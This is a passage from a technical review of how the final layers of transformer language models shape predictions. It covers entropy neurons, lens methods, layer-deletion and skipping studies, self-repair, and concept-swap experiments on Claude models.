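Other components change the model's confidence without favouring a particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons in the last layer. These neurons make the residual stream vector longer, but mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores. The final normalization then shrinks the whole vector, which shrinks every logit. For example, if there are only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2, halving both logits lowers the leading token's probability from 88 to 73 percent, but that token still ranks first.

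One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is especially active when a passage repeats and the model becomes very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues kept this neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, the entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out they are, fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confident and wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift predictions towards or away from each token's general frequency. These neurons affect tokens unequally, so they could change which token ranks first.

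Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a similar effect in factual recall. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, the final layer suppressed correct answers. Its attention heads promoted frequent tokens, and its feed-forward part pushed the hidden state towards an average token. Lv and colleagues interpret this as protection against overconfidence.

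Their finding may explain Qwen's errors. Datta and colleagues think Qwen prefers "1" because a letter usually occurs only once in a word in its training text. If the final layer pushes towards common answers, that push can decide the answer when the evidence is weak, as it may be in counting, but will only reduce the model's confidence when the correct answer is far ahead.

Not every study finds that the last layer opposes the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that the last feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M almost always contributed positively, although individual neurons in it worked in the opposite direction. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) finds that a small set of components in the middle to late layers inflates the confidence a model expresses in words.

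### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* examines what the last feed-forward part of GPT-2 Small does on ordinary text. Over the whole last layer, the share of tokens predicted correctly rises from 34.4 to 39.0 percent with the logit lens, but only from 37.3 to 39.0 percent with the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to the previous layer's state. That correction can achieve 2.9 of the 4.6 points that the last layer appears to add, so most of the apparent improvement reflects a change of format, as the late-readout account would predict.

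*Darkness Visible* describes the feed-forward part as handling exceptions. Seven of its 3,072 neurons, which the paper calls consensus neurons, usually fire together on predictable text, such as punctuation and function words. They tend not to fire at rare word fragments and paragraph breaks. Neuron 2123 then fires strongly, on about 11 percent of tokens.

Neuron 2123 belongs to a group of 20 neurons. Five push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten lower the scores of wrong candidates or help complete split words, and five respond to paragraph and clause boundaries. Removing neuron 2123 alone makes almost no difference, so it only indicates that the group is active.

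In one example, given the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model already favours "moon" before the last feed-forward part. Adding the output of the first five neurons shifts the prediction towards "the", and adding the roughly 3,000 neurons outside the named groups brings back "moon". The analysis adds these outputs in stages, but the model adds them all at once.

Four of the 20 neurons, including number 2123, are also among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. This overlap may explain why, in *Darkness Visible*, removing the five neurons that promote common words hardly affects the model's predictions, even though they account for 54 percent of the size of the feed-forward output on exceptional tokens. Much of their output may go in directions that the unembedding ignores.

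The effect of the feed-forward part depends on how many consensus neurons fire. When none fire, it raises the probability of the correct next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points. The average gain shrinks to 1.4 points when four fire, and when all seven fire, the probability falls by 2.0 points. Five or more fire on 89 percent of tokens, so the feed-forward part usually lowers the correct token's probability slightly. *Darkness Visible* calls it counterproductive in these cases and suggests that skipping it could save computation and improve predictions.

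An earlier paper by the same author casts doubt on this. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position $i$. Removing the feed-forward part raised perplexity by 43.3 percent where consensus broke down and by 10.1 percent where all seven neurons agreed.

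A component can lower the average probability of the correct token and still improve perplexity. Suppose it lowers one correct token from 90 to 80 percent and raises another from 0.1 to 2 percent. The average falls from about 45 to 41 percent, but perplexity improves from 33 to 8 because it heavily penalizes probabilities near zero. So the feed-forward part may be making predictions less confident on predictable text, whereas researchers have proposed, based on experiments that delete layers, that a final stage sharpens predictions.

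### Correct answers lost after misleading examples

Later layers can also reverse an answer by bringing in misleading information from the prompt. Halawi and colleagues gave models classification tasks with up to 40 solved examples. In some prompts the labels were all consistently wrong, so every positive review, for instance, was labelled "negative". In the early layers, logit lens accuracy was similar after correct and incorrect examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what the researchers call critical layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, these were layers 13 and 14 for nearly all datasets.

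They then zeroed the later layers, so the model had to answer from an intermediate state. The table gives the average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Model | Layers zeroed | Wrong examples: full model, shortened model | Correct examples: full model, shortened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | after 16 | 37.4%, 47.7% | 65.5%, 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | after 30 | 42.0%, 44.6% | 54.2%, 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | after 32 | 45.2%, 46.1% | 61.7%, 62.2% |

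The improvement is clear only in GPT-J. There, zeroing just the late attention heads worked almost as well as zeroing whole layers, while zeroing just the late feed-forward parts had little effect. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attend to the labels of similar examples and promote those labels. Removing these heads reduced the gap in accuracy between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones by an average of 38.9 percent. In the counting experiments, by contrast, the last feed-forward part was at least as important as attention.

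The model may be right to follow the examples, since they may define a new meaning for the labels. Halawi and colleagues tested this on a sentiment task by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The early layers then did no better than chance, so their success with the original labels depended on the ordinary meaning of those words. From about the middle of GPT-J onward, the layers seem to replace that meaning with the pattern in the prompt.

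*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) lets models stop at an intermediate layer. On most of its datasets, stopping early gave better answers than the full model when the context was harmful. Some settings did this without significantly reducing accuracy when the context was helpful.

### How often late layers reverse an answer

Most of these studies report averages, which don't show how often the top answer changes. *Darkness Visible* reports these changes in GPT-2 Small for the 77,950 tokens on which all seven consensus neurons fired. The last feed-forward layer moved the correct token into first place in 7,674 cases (9.8 percent) and out of first place in 3,530 (4.5 percent). In the remaining 86 percent, it changed the probabilities but not whether the correct token ranked first.

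The tuned lens readings give a similar estimate for the whole model. The correct token ranked first at some layer for 47 percent of tokens but at the output for only 39 percent, so the model lost about one in six of the correct tokens it had ranked first. Some of these were probably lucky guesses of common words in the earliest layers. In the last layer, 3.0 percent of all tokens ranked first for the first time, but accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, so at least 1.3 percent must have dropped out of first place there.

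When GPT-J is given misleading examples, its later layers reduce the number of correct answers by a net 10 per 100 questions. More than 10 answers may have changed from right to wrong, because any that changed from wrong to right would offset some of the losses. Stolfo and colleagues report that entropy neurons rarely change the top token. Datta and colleagues give no comparable count, so the number of Qwen's wrong answers that were right two layers earlier is unknown.

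## Deleting and skipping layers: what the model loses without its last ones

GPT-J gave more correct answers when Halawi and colleagues zeroed its later layers, but only on prompts that contained wrong examples. On ordinary text, a model usually predicts worse when a layer is removed, and how much worse it predicts is a first measure of how much it depends on that layer.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so researchers can delete layer $l$ by setting its additions to zero, which makes $h_l = h_{l-1}$.

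### Deleting one layer or swapping two

Lad, Lee and colleagues, in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 11 before layer 10. Using varied text, they measured how often the altered model's most probable token matched the original's.

The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions when layers were deleted or swapped. This range presumably leaves out the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. The middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. The gradual-refinement account predicts this tolerance. If layer 11 depended heavily on layer 10's result, running layer 11 first should have broken the computation.

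The damage was greatest in the first and last layers. Without the first layer, the models spread their predictions over many tokens instead of repeating a single one. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer extends the input stage, which converts token vectors into the form the other layers use. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

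Belrose and colleagues also deleted layers and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer, including the last, barely raised perplexity. The choice of metric can't easily explain this disagreement about the last layer, because perplexity rises sharply when predictions become very diffuse. The models may differ, or a swap may do more harm at the end of the stack than a deletion. The last layer has some effect even in the GPT-2 family, which tolerates deletions well, since Balogh clearly raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity by removing only the feed-forward part of its last layer.

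### A layer that supplies the format

Deleting the last layer differs from deleting any other. No later layer can process the state, so the unembedding decodes it directly:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{L-1}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_{L-1})$$

Deleting a model's last layer gives exactly the same output as applying the logit lens one layer before the end, so agreement between the two methods isn't independent evidence. If the state contains the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode, both methods will miss it.

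A layer can therefore be necessary even if it plays no part in selecting the concept. Layer 6 of the toy model, for example, only copies the city to where the unembedding can use it.

Researchers can estimate how much of a layer's contribution is formatting by replacing the layer with a fixed correction that has no access to the context. The tuned lens is one such correction, and in *Darkness Visible* it recovered most of the accuracy that the last layer of GPT-2 Small seems to add. The rest requires something a fixed correction can't do, such as responding to particular words in the text.

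Formatting may also explain the damage from swapping the last two layers. Both layers still run, but each receives an input unlike its training inputs. If the last layer prepares the state for the unembedding, then after the swap the second-to-last layer receives a state already in output format.

The diffuse predictions fit the late-readout account but are weak evidence for it. A model that chose between close candidates in its last layer would also become less certain without that layer, and an average over many tokens doesn't show whether a different answer became the most likely one in particular cases.

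Training seems to influence which layers do this formatting. Curth and colleagues found that words for family relations became readable at markedly different depths in model families with similar architectures. They suggest that some training methods more strongly favor keeping the residual stream aligned with the unembedding.

Their fine-tuning experiments suggest the same thing. When they trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories, the logit lens could decode family words in much earlier layers, especially in the larger models. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on only the attention parts, the depth at which the words could be decoded hardly changed. A difference in training could therefore be why GPT-2 tolerates a swap at the end of the stack when other models do not.

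### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four stages. They say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

The first stage, detokenization, combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. The evidence includes early layers that attend more to nearby tokens and attention heads that join the pieces of a word. One such head, in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B, attends most strongly from the last piece of a word like "refurbishments" to the first piece. This pattern was absent when the tokens did not form a word. Busigin and Pinter's patches in Llama 2 7B provide causal evidence for this stage.

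In the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes properties of the text, such as what a word means in its context. The researchers tested this by training linear probes to judge whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Peak accuracy was only about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the signal is weak. At these depths, the logit lens predictions were still spread widely over possible next words. Information about the meaning therefore seems to be present before the predictions narrow to particular words.

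Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint, where the logit lens predictions start to become more confident and move towards the final output. Lad and colleagues attribute this partly to prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few tokens. They identified these neurons from the weights alone. If a feed-forward neuron adds the vector $w$ to the residual stream, its effect on all the logits is proportional to

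$$W_U\, w$$

A neuron counts as a prediction neuron if this list contains a few large positive values among many small ones, and as a suppression neuron if the few large values are negative. Prediction neurons became common in the second half of the layers and peaked at about 85 percent depth. They were up to eight times as dense in the best Phi models as in GPT-2.

The researchers also tested whether such neurons work as a group. They trained probes on neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". A probe that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. But the probe had an easier task, because it had to answer only one yes-or-no question, while the model has to predict every kind of token.

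The fourth stage, residual sharpening, covers roughly the last tenth of the layers. Prediction neurons become rarer there, suppression neurons outnumber them, and the feed-forward parts produce larger outputs. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers remove features the model no longer needs and lower the scores of unlikely tokens. To test this, they ran five consecutive layers twice each. Repeating layers from the second half made the final predictions more confident, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent depth also improved benchmark scores.

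In the plotted models, five layers make up 10 to 18 percent of the total, so a repeated block can easily include layers from the previous stage. Repeating layers that promote a word would also make the model more confident, whether or not the final layers normally sharpen predictions. On family stories, Curth and colleagues saw predictions become more spread out in the final layers, so "sharpening" doesn't always describe what these layers do.

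### The second half and the last few layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that models underuse the entire second half of their layers. This seems to conflict with the damage caused by removing the last layers. The paper's main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school mathematics problems.

They first measured how large each layer's addition is relative to the residual stream it receives:

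$$c_l = \frac{\lVert h_l - h_{l-1} \rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1} \rVert}$$

This ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again in the last few layers. The stream gets longer as layers add to it, so an addition of the same length turns it less. For example, an addition of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 20 turns it by 27 degrees, but it turns a vector of length 100 by only 6 degrees. This growth would explain a gradual decline, but not such a sudden drop. The direction of the additions also changed at the same depth. Most layers before the midpoint partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while most layers after the midpoint reinforced it.

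The researchers then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected the current token's prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. They also skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The smaller effect on output predictions mentioned in the paper's summary applies only to predictions for later tokens.

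Some decline in influence on later tokens is inevitable, because a state can affect another position only through attention in a later layer, and few such layers remain near the end of the stack. But at the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B, 40 layers still remain.

The two sets of results fit together better if we separate the last few layers from the rest of the second half.

| Layers | Deleting one, Lad and colleagues | Size of additions, Csordás and colleagues | Skipping one: current token | Skipping one: later tokens |
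|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, after the earliest layers | little damage | fairly steady | important | important |
| Second half, before the last few | little damage | much smaller | important | almost no effect |
| Last few | severe damage in some models | larger again | important | almost no effect, with a few exceptions |

In an 80-layer model, the second half is layers 41 to 80 and the last tenth is layers 73 to 80. A finding about layers 41 to 72 is no evidence that the final layers are dispensable, and in both studies the final layers differ noticeably from those just before them.

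The studies in the table still disagree about the middle layers, which appear unimportant in one and important for the current token in the other. The main reason is probably that the researchers summarized their results differently. Lad and colleagues report the share of predictions that stay the same, whereas Csordás and colleagues report the largest change at any position in any prompt. Suppose that skipping a layer leaves 19 of 20 predictions intact and switches the other from complete certainty about one word to complete certainty about another. Lad and colleagues would report 95 percent agreement, while Csordás and colleagues would report $\sqrt{2}$, the largest possible straight-line distance between the old and new probabilities. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a model may need some late layers only rarely.

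They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token. The logit lens supports this, since its top five tokens began to match the final ones around the same midpoint. But a small refinement can change which of two close candidates ranks first, so these results don't rule out late decisions on individual tokens.

The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 family, and Qwen 3 32B seemed to use all its layers. Its early layers worked largely independently of each other, and the model began to combine information across positions only at about layer 40. Agarwal's patching also found factual answers unusually late in a Qwen model, although that model was smaller and from an earlier generation.

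To find out what additional layers do, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar processing over more steps, though they tested only this pair. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, its later states should have been harder to predict from the smaller model's.

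### Self-repair

The loss from deleting a layer can understate how much the layer does in normal operation, because later components can make up for part of its missing output. McGrath and colleagues call this the hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda study it in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a layer normally adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and later layers add 2 more than usual when it is missing, deleting it lowers the logit by only 1.

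In GPT-2 Small, for example, the suppressing heads suppress less when the heads that promote a name are missing. The final normalization can also compensate, without any component changing its behaviour. Suppose two components each add 2 to the coordinate for the correct answer, and the other coordinate is 3. The vector (4, 3) has a length of 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the answer a value of 0.8. If the scale stayed the same, deleting one component would reduce this to 0.4. But the new vector, (2, 3), has a length of only 3.6, so rescaling gives 0.55, which restores more than a third of the loss.

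Redundancy has an effect on deletion experiments similar to that of self-repair. In self-repair, other components change what they do after the deletion, whereas redundant components were already producing the same answer. Lad and colleagues think the residual stream encourages redundancy, because training can build several short paths through the layers that work in parallel.

Self-repair also affects the comparison between middle and final layers. When a researcher deletes a middle layer, dozens of later layers may compensate, but only the normalization follows the last layer. Deletion therefore probably understates the role of middle layers more than that of final ones, making the final layers look more special than they are. Removing all layers after a certain depth, as Halawi and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the layers that could compensate are also gone, but it can't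 show what any single layer contributed.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

Averages could hide a special role for late layers if models need them mainly for difficult questions. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score stayed flat as difficulty increased, both for competition mathematics problems at different levels and for factual questions that require different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. If harder questions relied more on late layers, the score should have risen.

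However, they measured a layer's importance by its influence on later tokens, and their experiments show that layers in the second half of the model have almost no such influence. The depth score therefore can't detect extra computation that the final layers do on the current token.

Curth and colleagues had more control over difficulty because their family stories connect two people through a chain of two to ten relations. The answer is always a single token. In four of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, and they rarely solved the task.

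Patching showed another way the models used more depth on harder stories. The researchers changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original state at that word. In longer stories, restoring it stopped working at an earlier layer, so the information had already moved to later positions. The models therefore began to combine the relations sooner, which need not involve the final layers. In stories only about siblings, the information also began to reach the last position sooner, but this did not happen in stories with more varied family relations.

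These results partly contradict a study by Hu and colleagues (2025), which, according to Curth and colleagues, found no link between difficulty and depth. Curth's team suspects that the study missed the effect because it averaged over all the tokens of long answers.

Fine-tuning made the link clearer. After Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, correct answers to longer stories appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in their training, and lost their general language ability. Models trained with LoRA kept both abilities and solved short and long stories at similar depths. The researchers suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on the training stories has no spare layers for longer ones. They also think that having to handle ordinary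 language limits how many layers a model can use for reasoning.

Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic made only a marginal difference. A transformer can evidently learn to use more depth for harder steps, but ordinary training on text doesn't seem to encourage it much.

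### Tokens whose predictions settle late

Difficulty also varies from one token to the next within a single answer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning, and counted the tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers. For each token $t$, they compared the logit lens distribution $p_{t,l}$ at every layer with the final distribution $p_{t,L}$. The settling depth is the first layer where the two are close enough:

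$$c_t = \min\{\, l : \mathrm{JSD}(p_{t,L},\, p_{t,l}) \le 0.5 \,\}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric version of the KL divergence that has an upper limit. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if it settles in about the last 15 percent of the layers, such as layers 31 to 36 in a 36-layer model.

In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, words such as "and" and "is" settled early. Tokens after "+" or "=" settled late, as did the answer "13" when it first appeared. When the model repeated "13", the number settled in earlier layers, probably because the model could copy it from the text.

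Chen and colleagues then calculated the share of late-settling tokens in each response. They tested eight model settings on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses per question. They sorted the responses into five groups by this share and correlated it with accuracy. The average correlation was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for response length. They also used the share in a short opening passage to select promising responses. This method was at least as accurate as a majority vote over all responses and used about half the computation.

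With only five groups, the individual correlations are unstable. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the correlation was 0.86 on the 2025 edition of one mathematics competition and −0.66 on the 2024 edition. The share may also reflect what a response contains more than how the model processes it. A response with more calculations and fewer connecting words will have more late-settling tokens and may be more accurate for the same reason.

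A layer can also meet the threshold before the final answer becomes the lens's top token. If the final output puts all its probability on one token and the divergence is measured in bits, with a maximum of 1, a layer counts as settled once the lens gives that token about 30 percent. Another token may still have the remaining 70 percent. The definition also uses the first layer that meets the threshold, so a prediction that later moves away and returns still counts as settling early.

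The state may also have determined the token well before the lens could read it. Researchers could test this for a token such as "13" by taking the state at the preceding position, at 80 percent depth, and patching it into a similar calculation with a different result. If the second calculation then produced "13", the state would already have been enough to determine the token before the layers that count as deep thinking.

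## Unspoken words in Claude: the change in the final layers

The logit lens shows how close a layer is to the token a model is about to write. But middle layers can also represent words the model never writes, such as the unstated step in a two-step question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They found that the middle layers mainly represent concepts relevant to the current task, and that the last few layers switch to representing the next token.

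Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some also used the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by relative depth, so "layer 38" is 38 percent of the way through the model. They compare the middle layers to the "global workspace" proposed by a theory in neuroscience, but take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

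### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens shows which words a state tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose a researcher adds a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. If $\delta$ is small, its effect at position $t'$ is approximately linear:

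$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that specifies how much each coordinate of the final state changes when each coordinate of the earlier state does. It varies with the context, because the same concept can have different uses in different texts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 passages of general text, over all positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward:

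$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \text{ over all passages and all pairs } t \le t'$$

The lens then applies this average effect to a whole state, followed by the usual normalization and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

In the toy model with six layers, the state after layer 3 on a Paris prompt is (2, 0), which the logit lens reads as an even split between the two cities. Raising $x$ by 1 at that point raises both $x$ and $y$ by 1 at the end, because layer 6 copies $x$ into $y$. Raising $y$ by 1 raises only $y$. The Jacobian lens therefore computes

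$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 2\end{pmatrix}$$

and gives "Paris" a probability of 98 percent, three layers before the logit lens does.

For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. They suggest that the last layer specializes in calibrating predictions and contains less information about meaning, as expected under the late-correction account.

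The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's output. This difference matters for one test prompt, where the answer is "red" and the unstated step is Mars. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed meaningless fragments below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" above it. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, so a researcher using only that lens might conclude that the model computed "red" before it computed "Mars".

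The comparison also adds to the doubt about whether the frequent words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers are the models' first guesses, though they studied other models. In the first third of Sonnet's layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because it adds the same vector for every input, so its predictions there were almost independent of the text.

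### Counting to five

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 receives the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply" and simply counts to five. In its middle layers, the Jacobian lens shows words for counting, as well as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" also rank near the top, presumably because of the instruction to introspect. In the last few layers, the next token replaces all of these words. Gurnee and colleagues call this final stage the "motor" regime because its representations drive the immediate output.

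A second experiment separates the two kinds of content more clearly. The model is told to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. After it has written the "ook" in "crookedly", the lens shows "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. When the model is told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens shows "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" before "edly". Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appear.

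"Orange" and "edly" are not candidates for the same place in the sentence, so the switch is not a late choice between them. The switch also doesn't show when the model settles on "edly". Toward the final layers, $J_l$ approaches the identity matrix, so the Jacobian lens must eventually show the next token in any model. Before that, it mixes effects on the next token with effects on later ones. In most layers it predicted the next token less accurately than even the logit lens, and the tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth. So some information about the next token is available before the Jacobian lens shows it, and only a patch could establish when that information is enough to produce the token.

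### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues first compared the lens directions to find where the stages begin and end. Each token in the vocabulary has one direction at each layer, and a change along that direction makes the model more likely to say the token. For each pair of layers, they measured whether tokens with similar directions in one layer also had similar directions in the other. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short final one. Four other measures changed at about the same depths as the boundaries between these blocks.

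| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the next token | almost never | slowly increasing | steeply increasing |
| How sharply the reading peaks on a few words | hardly at all | sharply | less sharply |
| How often the top word stays the same at nearby positions | about as often as chance | much more often | close to chance again |
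| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions occupy | small | most | larger still |

They place the boundaries at about layers 38 and 92. The final band is roughly the last 8 percent of the stack, close to this report's definition of the final layers as the last tenth.

The boundaries are approximate. The sampled layers are about 4 percentage points apart, so only two lie above layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this spacing makes the transitions look more abrupt than they are, and that some models change more gradually. They also call their choice of upper boundary somewhat post hoc, because they have no principled definition that separates the two kinds of representation. The next token sometimes appears in the middle band too.

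All of these measures depend on the Jacobian lens, so they could reflect the lens more than Claude. To check the lower boundary without the lens, the researchers gave the model ambiguous input. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a weighted mix of the token vectors for two countries. At each layer, they measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

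In the early layers, the state roughly followed the mix, so if one country contributed 30 percent, the state lay about 30 percent of the way towards it. From around layer 38, the state was close to one country or the other, and a small change in the mix could switch it abruptly. The model thus chooses between the two concepts a little over a third of the way through, long before the final layers. This choice occurs at the position of the country's name and concerns how the model reads the input, not what it will write next.

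The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had asked for a test of this kind. In the first draft of their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the paper they were commenting on had not shown an all-or-none transition, and proposed presenting stimuli at graded strengths. They accept that the later experiment shows ambiguity in the initial layers, then a quick transition to one of the two possibilities.

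### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether Claude uses the words that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the residual stream. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for, say, "spider" and "ant". The researchers first calculate how much of each direction the state contains, which gives two coordinates $c$. They then exchange the coordinates, written $\sigma(c)$, and leave the rest of the state unchanged:

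$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which separates the two coordinates even if the directions overlap. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. The swap changes much less of the state than a whole-state patch does.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". The table shows how often swaps worked on larger sets of prompts. The swaps generally covered all token positions in the relevant part of the prompt and a range of layers.

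| Task | Concept swapped | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 two-step factual questions | the unstated step | matched the new concept in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| One-step facts about countries | the country in the prompt | matched the new country in 42 of 48 cases |
| One-step facts about number words | the number in the prompt | matched the new number in 0 of 48 cases |
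| Questions about the language of a passage | the language | matched the new language in nearly every case |
| Continuing the same passage | the language | almost none |

The later layers seem to work out the answer from the concept. Across the two-step questions, swapping the unstated step, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the stack than swapping the answer directly. If the spider swap had worked only because the "spider" direction overlapped with the direction for "8", so that exchanging the animals also exchanged the answers, both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depths.

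A further test compared the lens directions with everything else that represents a concept. The researchers averaged states over prompts that implied the same unstated step in different ways, then split the average into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it produced the new answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. The remainder therefore worked mostly by changing those coordinates in later layers.

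When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long", so the directions with English labels affect the Chinese answer. They may still represent a concept that belongs to no language, as Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama 2.

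In another experiment, the model had to repeat or change its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether that choice had led to a good outcome. Before the answer, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping one for the other reversed the letter the model chose. Much as in the multiple-choice experiments with Olmo, the model first represents its choice in a form other than the letter it writes.

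These results favour late readout for questions that depend on a concept the model has to infer. The concept is present and determines the answer well before the last tenth of the layers. The results don't show exactly when the answer is settled, because the later layers still have to derive the number of legs from the concept of a spider.

One test of implied concepts used prompts that described France without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 had little effect when the model was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The early representation therefore helps the model avoid the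 word, while the later one promotes it. Most of layers 75 to 92 come before the final band, so the model is already promoting the word before the lens switches to showing the next token.

### A sum that finishes in the last layers

Opus 4.5 correctly completed the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with "49". At the last position, the intermediate result "21" reached the top of the Jacobian lens reading around layer 71. The next intermediate result, "42", reached the top about eight layers later, and "49" did so only in the final layers.

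Gurnee and colleagues checked this order without using lens directions. For each of the three values, they subtracted the average state for the true number from the average state for another number, then added the difference to one layer at a time. Changing the 21 affected the answer only around layer 71, changing the 42 affected it around layer 79, and changing the 49 affected it only in the last few layers.

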